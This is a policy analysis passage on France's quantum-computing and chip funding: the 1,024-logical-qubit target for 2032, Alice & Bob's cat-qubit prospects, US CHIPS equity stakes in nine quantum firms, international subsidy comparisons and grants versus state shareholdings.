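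Simulating materials may be a better first use, because physicists can choose models that are particularly hard for classical computers, but classical methods keep improving. In May 2026 the Australian company Q-CTRL announced that a quantum machine had simulated electrons in a one-dimensional material up to 3,000 times faster than a classical method. Its competitor Algorithmiq replied that a different classical method could produce similar results on a laptop in under three minutes. With a 1,024-qubit machine that had low error rates, researchers could attempt much larger simulations than Q-CTRL's. Such a machine would probably be valuable to researchers before it was valuable to industry.

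### Can a French company meet the date?

The strongest reason for optimism is that the target may come to require fewer physical qubits. At the ratio of physical to logical qubits in Alice & Bob's RSA design, 1,024 logical qubits would need about 16,000 cat qubits, or about 32,000 with the additional protection against bit-flips. Either machine is much more plausible than one with 1.3 million qubits. Progress abroad also helps, since French companies can use published codes and decoders, and Quantinuum has shown on real hardware that logical errors can fall more than tenfold per step.

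But the French companies are still far from the target. The machine that the CEA expects to open to users in 2027 has 18 cat qubits. To reach 16,000 by the end of 2032, Alice & Bob would have to double the number of cat qubits about every six months for five years, while also making phase-flips far rarer. A chip's wiring, cooling and control electronics become harder to manage as it grows, so later doublings are unlikely to be easier.

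Alice & Bob's roadmap is less ambitious than the government's, with 100 logical qubits planned for 2030, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Alice & Bob Cat Qubits Achieve Hour-Long Bit-Flip Resistance*. That would put the company well on track for the original target of 128 in 2032, but to meet the new one, it would need to increase its number of logical qubits tenfold in two years.

Neutral atoms might have been the most promising alternative. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes most of the building blocks as demonstrated and sets a logical gate error rate of about one in a million as the next goal. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review of the field, more cautiously says that going from tens of logical qubits to thousands "still faces enormous challenges". PROQCIMA no longer includes Pasqal, and none of its remaining companies use neutral atoms.

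A French machine with 1,024 logical qubits good enough to run RSA-sized calculations therefore looks unlikely by 2032, though a breakthrough in cat qubits could change that. A machine with 1,024 weakly protected qubits is much more likely but would be much less useful. According to Patton, both of PROQCIMA's prototypes should also be ready for industrialisation by then. That would require two companies to succeed with different technologies, and only Alice & Bob has published a detailed design for a machine with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits.

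The ministry could make the target more meaningful by specifying a calculation the machine must perform as well as a number of logical qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest an intermediate test, breaking an obsolete 512-bit form of encryption, which needs 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per attempt. Success would have no military value because an ordinary computer can also break this encryption, but anyone could check the answer, and a machine with weak logical qubits would fail. The ministry could set this test for the remaining companies before it chooses the last two in March 2032.

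## How the sums compare with spending elsewhere

The companies left in PROQCIMA compete with foreign firms for engineers, investors and customers, so their chances of success depend partly on what other governments spend. Announced totals are a poor measure of that spending, because one government's figure may cover three years and another's ten, and €1 billion in loans costs taxpayers far less than €1 billion in grants.

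### The American stakes in nine quantum companies

On 21 May 2026, the day before Macron's speech, the US Commerce Department announced letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion, about €1.73 billion at that week's exchange rate. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026), published by NIST, the department's standards agency, lists the sums. The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

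| Company | Technology | Maximum award | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, through its subsidiary Anderon | Foundry for superconducting chips | $1 billion | Final on 16 September |
| GlobalFoundries | Foundry for several types of qubit | $375 million | Final on 8 September |
| D-Wave | Superconducting circuits | $100 million | Final on 8 September |
| PsiQuantum | Light | $100 million | Final on 8 September |
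| Quantinuum | Ions | $100 million | Final on 8 September |
| Rigetti | Superconducting circuits | $100 million | Final on 8 September |
| Atom Computing | Single atoms | $100 million | Final on 13 November |
| Diraq | Silicon | $38 million | Final on 24 November |
| Infleqtion | Single atoms | $100 million | No final award found |

The letters were non-binding, as Quantum Computing Report noted, but the department turned most of them into contracts within four months. Hsiao (2026) reported the first five in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. IBM (2026) announced the largest award a week later. NIST announced the last two in *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). Together the eight contracts are worth up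 to $1.913 billion, or 95% of the plan. In August, Infleqtion (2026) told investors that its money still depended on a final agreement and government approval.

France has moved more slowly than the United States since May, partly because its plan was less developed when it was announced. The Americans had already chosen their companies and set the sums, while France announced a total and left most of the choices for later.

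More than two thirds of the American money goes to the two foundries. Anderon makes wafers for other companies as well as IBM, and by September its factory was processing its first quantum wafers. GlobalFoundries' award is much smaller than the €1.8 billion France granted it for Crolles, so the size of the subsidy wasn't what kept it from investing there.

#### What the government gets in return

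The department takes a minority, non-controlling stake in every company. Under the letter described in Rigetti's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, Rigetti would receive $100 million over three years and issue shares for the full amount. The price per share would be 15% below the lowest of the closing prices on 5 May, 20 May and the day of the award.

Suppose those prices were $20, $18 and $25:

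- Price the government pays: $18 × 0.85 = $15.30
- Shares it receives: $100 million ÷ $15.30 ≈ 6.5 million
- Value of those shares on the day of the award: 6.5 million × $25 ≈ $163 million

If the share price on the day of the award were the lowest of the three, the government would receive shares worth $100 million ÷ 0.85, or about $118 million, at that day's price. That is the minimum under this formula.

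According to Ivezic's *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (2026), D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum gave the department shares worth their full awards at signing, but they will receive about half the money only if they meet milestones.

The $2 billion is therefore probably not a subsidy in the French sense. If Rigetti could have sold the same shares on the stock market at the going price, it would have raised more than $100 million and received it at once. In practice, a large sale would have pushed the price down, and the government's backing has some value of its own. The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* reported that the companies' shares moved sharply on the news. But a French company that receives a €100 million grant keeps all its shares and is better off by close to €100 million.

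### Public money for quantum technology

| Country | Plan | Per year | Form | Pledged or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €1 billion, 2026–2030 | €200 million | Grants, purchases and shares; split not published | Pledged |
| United States | $2.013 billion for nine companies | About €580 million if all awards last three years | Cash in exchange for shares | 95% under contract; payment partly depends on milestones |
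| Germany | About €3 billion, 2023–2026 | About €750 million | Mostly research funding | Budget plan of 2023 |
| United Kingdom | £2.5 billion over ten years from 2024 | About €290 million | Research funding and purchases | Pledge of 2023 |
| China | No official total | Unknown | Laboratories, grants and state investment funds | Unknown |

France's figure is the smallest of the four available, but the gap with Germany is narrower than it looks. The German plan includes money that research institutes would have received anyway, while the French €1 billion is on top of the ordinary budgets of the CEA and CNRS. Germany's economy is also about one and a half times as large as France's. The American row excludes ordinary federal spending on quantum research, which has been roughly $1 billion a year.

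Analysts have for years put China's quantum spending at about $15 billion, often beside other countries' annual or five-year budgets, but Beijing has never published a total that would confirm it. Nobody has established which years the figure covers, or how far it combines building costs with research, or provincial promises with central spending. Spread over five years, it would be about €2.6 billion a year, but over fifteen years it would be less than €900 million. In March 2025 officials announced a state-backed venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan (roughly €125 billion) over 20 years, but quantum companies have to share it with AI and other industries, so it doesn't provide a separate figure for quantum. China may well spend more than any European country, but the $15 billion estimate is too unclear to tell how much more.

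French funding per company could come close to American funding. If half of the €1 billion went in equal shares to the four companies left in PROQCIMA, each would receive €25 million a year for five years. Rigetti's $100 million over three years comes to about €29 million a year. The French government has not said it will divide the money this way, and the other half would have to cover everything else in the strategy.

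#### Private investors

The gap in private investment is much larger. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in September 2025, nearly as much as France has pledged for its whole quantum strategy over five years. Quantinuum raised about $600 million the same month, and the Finnish company IQM about $320 million. IonQ, a publicly traded American company, sold $2 billion of new shares in October 2025. The French rounds, €100 million for Alice & Bob and €130 million for Quandela, were several times smaller than PsiQuantum's.

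Quantinuum also turned to the stock market in 2026, with a prospectus offering new shareholders 10.2% of the economic interest in the company. IBM can pay for quantum research from its other businesses. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Signs $2.01 Billion Letters of Intent for Nine Quantum Firms*, IBM plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum technology over five years. That is at least €1.7 billion a year, more than eight times the annual amount of new French public money.

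### Chip subsidies

| Country | Plan | Per year | Form | Pledged or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €550 million for IPCEI AST | €110 million over five years | Not announced; earlier aid was almost all grants | Pledged; no company announced |
| United States | Up to $52 billion under the 2022 law | About €9 billion over five years | Mainly grants; some now exchanged for shares | Most factory awards under contract by early 2025 |
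| China | Third national chip fund, 344 billion yuan (2024) | About €9 billion if invested over five years | Shares | Capital promised by the state and state banks |
| Japan | At least 10 trillion yen up to 2030, for chips and AI (2024) | About €8 billion | Grants, shares and loan guarantees | Pledged; part already granted |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won (2025) | No reliable yearly figure | Largely cheap loans | Pledged |

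South Korea's total is worth about €20 billion, but loans have to be converted to an equivalent grant value before they can be compared with grants. If a state lends a company €1 billion for ten years at two percentage points below the market rate, the company has to repay the €1 billion but saves €20 million a year in interest. At a discount rate of 5%, those savings are worth about €154 million today, so the loan helps the company about as much as a grant of that size.

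The French row also understates France's support for chips, because the €550 million is one programme, whereas the American figure covers a whole national law. The Cour des comptes counted €8.7 billion of planned French chip aid from 2018 to 2030, or about €670 million a year. The American economy is about nine times as large, so the equivalent American effort would be €6 billion a year. Relative to the size of its economy, France was therefore planning about two thirds as much as the United States, although the American figure leaves out a large tax credit for building chip factories.

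That older total included the grants for Crolles. The new programme adds much less, €550 million over five years. Germany has promised more than €3 billion for its part of the same IPCEI.

#### What €110 million a year can buy

The chip funding can pay for pilot lines and chip designs. STMicroelectronics' packaging line in Tours costs $60 million, about half of one year's funding. VSORA had raised some $65.7 million in total before its latest investor joined, so the state could match that for nearly two such companies every year. A research line on the scale of FAMES would be hard to fund, since the French part alone would use up the whole chip budget for more than six years.

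France's €550 million for chips would cover only about 3% of the cost of a leading-edge factory. In April 2024, TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about €19 billion each. Its US grant of up to $6.6 billion was about a tenth of the planned cost. A grant for a tenth of the cost of just one factory would be more than three times the French chip budget. Japan is trying to return to leading-edge chipmaking after leaving it, and Rapidus, the company its government is backing to make 2-nanometre chips, has said it needs about 5 trillion yen, or nearly €30 billion.

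Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. At that rate, they spent €110 million, the amount France would spend annually on all seven technology fields, about every three hours. But they mostly buy chips, so their spending is a better guide to the size of the market than to the cost of entering it. Nvidia's research budget is a better comparison for a company that wants to design an accelerator. It was $12.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about a hundred times the annual French spending.

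### Is France spending too little on too many things?

Critics can argue from these figures that the sums are too small to matter, because in some industries a company that invests less than a certain minimum gets nothing for its money. They can also argue that France makes things worse by dividing small sums among many aims.

The argument that the sums are too small is right for leading-edge manufacturing, since paying for 3% of a factory produces no chips. It is weaker for quantum computing, where no company has yet shown which design will work and a prototype costs far less than a chip factory. Large budgets also don't guarantee results. For years, China's first national chip funds had more to invest than any European programme, but in 2022 several managers connected with them came under investigation for corruption.

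The second argument applies to both sums, but dividing money isn't always a mistake. The American quantum plan also covers five types of qubit. Its officials tried to make this affordable by tying each award to a few engineering problems and by paying for foundries that several companies can use. Rigetti (2026), for example, has to work on smaller readout electronics, larger refrigerators and better-connected chips. A French grant of €20 million could be useful if its objectives were equally narrow. The same amount spent on a general promise to strengthen an industry would be hard to trace later.

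#### Choosing a few steps

Defenders of the French approach can answer that a country can matter in the chip industry without making whole chips. The closest French test of that idea is the Nano 2022 programme, which was of a similar scale. It sped up the development of products such as Soitec's silicon carbide wafers, but nobody could show that it had made France less exposed to shortages. The evidence therefore supports specialisation more as a way to make better products than as a way to secure supplies.

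Europe would like to repeat the success of ASML, which specialised in machines for printing chips. That success took decades and did not rely on governments alone. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research and to buy shares in the company. A state can pay for the early years of a specialist like this, but after that the company needs customers who depend on it enough to pay for the next generation of its technology.

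#### Buying the first machines

A government can also make a small budget go further by being an early customer. Britain is trying this with ProQure, a programme to buy quantum computers in stages. In December 2026 it gave the American company Infleqtion a £14 million first-phase contract to build a machine with 1,000 physical qubits in Britain, according to Infleqtion (2026). The company expected revenue of about $43 million for 2026, so the contract is worth about two fifths of that.

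So even one order can matter a great deal to a young company. But the British order went to an American firm, and a French buyer that wants to build up French companies would have to restrict its choice and might get a worse machine. Repeat orders are also more useful than single ones. In the 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, enough for manufacturers to learn how to make them cheaply. Alice & Bob can learn how to install and support a computer by selling GENCI one 18-qubit machine, but it will learn very little about producing them in quantity.

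#### Attracting private capital

Théau Peronnin, the chief executive of Alice & Bob, told Patton that public funding forces companies to deliver and helps to "create champions". His company benefits from that funding, but his claim that it forces companies to deliver is plausible when the state pays by milestone, because investors can then see whether a company has met its milestones.

The American deals offer only limited evidence that public money attracts an equal amount of private money. IBM is adding $1 billion of its own to the government's $1 billion for Anderon, but it plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum technology and might have built a foundry anyway. PsiQuantum raised its $1 billion eight months before it signed a letter of intent, so its private money came first.

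In France, too, it is hard to show how much private investment public money causes. At the ratio Deloitte found for Nano 2022, the €550 million would come with about €2.5 billion of private investment, some of which would have happened anyway. Public money is most likely to change an investor's decision when the company is too risky for a bank and too small to attract a large American fund.

#### Pooling with other states

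An adviser to Macron, quoted in *Le Monde* and translated by The Quantum Insider, said France needed to be "much more proactive at European level" in the negotiations over the next EU budget. The quantum computers Ruby and Jade show that joint purchases can work, since one European project gave France and Germany similar machines and a common system to write software for.

In an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), each state spends its own money on its own companies, so the pooling is limited. TSMC and its three European partners pool more in Dresden, where they share the costs of a single factory that they own together. The EU's proposed equity fund could do the same with public money, but it has no agreed budget.

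### Grants compared with equity stakes

The American government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had promised but not yet paid. State shareholdings therefore weren't quite as new to the United States as Electronics360's *The US government is now a quantum VC* (2026) claimed. The article called them familiar in China, France and Germany. France has long used both shareholdings and grants, although the aid in its 2022 chip strategy was almost all grants.

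Suppose a state puts €100 million into a company worth €900 million, and compare what it gets back:

| Form of support | Company fails | Company ends up worth €1 billion | Company ends up worth €3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless a clawback applies |
| Repayable advance | Nothing | €100 million | €100 million |
| 10% of the shares | Nothing | €100 million | €300 million |

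The state bears the loss in the first column whichever instrument it chooses. Shares have an advantage when the state backs several risky companies, because one success can cover the losses on the others. If the state buys €100 million stakes in five companies and four fail, it breaks even if the fifth stake grows to €500 million. With repayable advances it would recover only €100 million, and with grants nothing. By the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded far above the $20.47 at which the US government had bought most of its stake, but one company in a rising market is weak evidence for the policy.

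Taking shares gives the state a possible gain but dilutes existing shareholders, since each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. Rigetti lists this dilution among its risks. A founder with a promising project may therefore prefer a grant, and a large, cash-rich company may build elsewhere rather than give up shares. This limits how far France could copy the American terms when trying to attract a foreign factory.

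Buying shares is also an imprecise way to fund a single project. A grant can cover a specific production line at STMicroelectronics, and the state can stop paying if the company doesn't build it. The value of a stake, however, depends on everything else the company sells. The American contracts address this by combining the two approaches. The government gets shares at the start but releases part of the cash only when the company reaches its milestones.

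Neither instrument gives the state much control by itself. The American stakes are passive, so the government could not use them to stop a company from moving its research abroad. D-Wave (2026) said when announcing its letter that it planned to spend some of its award on facilities in Canada. An ordinary minority stake would not have let France stop Pasqal from listing in New York either. To do that, France would have needed a right of veto in the company's statutes, like the special share it holds in Thales, or a condition in the PROQCIMA contract, which Pasqal would have had to accept before receiving any money.

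A veto over a start-up's sale makes its shares worth less to everyone else. The French state can take its profit only when the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange, and the highest price for a quantum company will often come from the United States. A French minister who blocked a sale to protect sovereignty would also give up part of the return that justified buying the shares. The American government doesn't face this choice with D-Wave or Rigetti, which are already listed in the United States.
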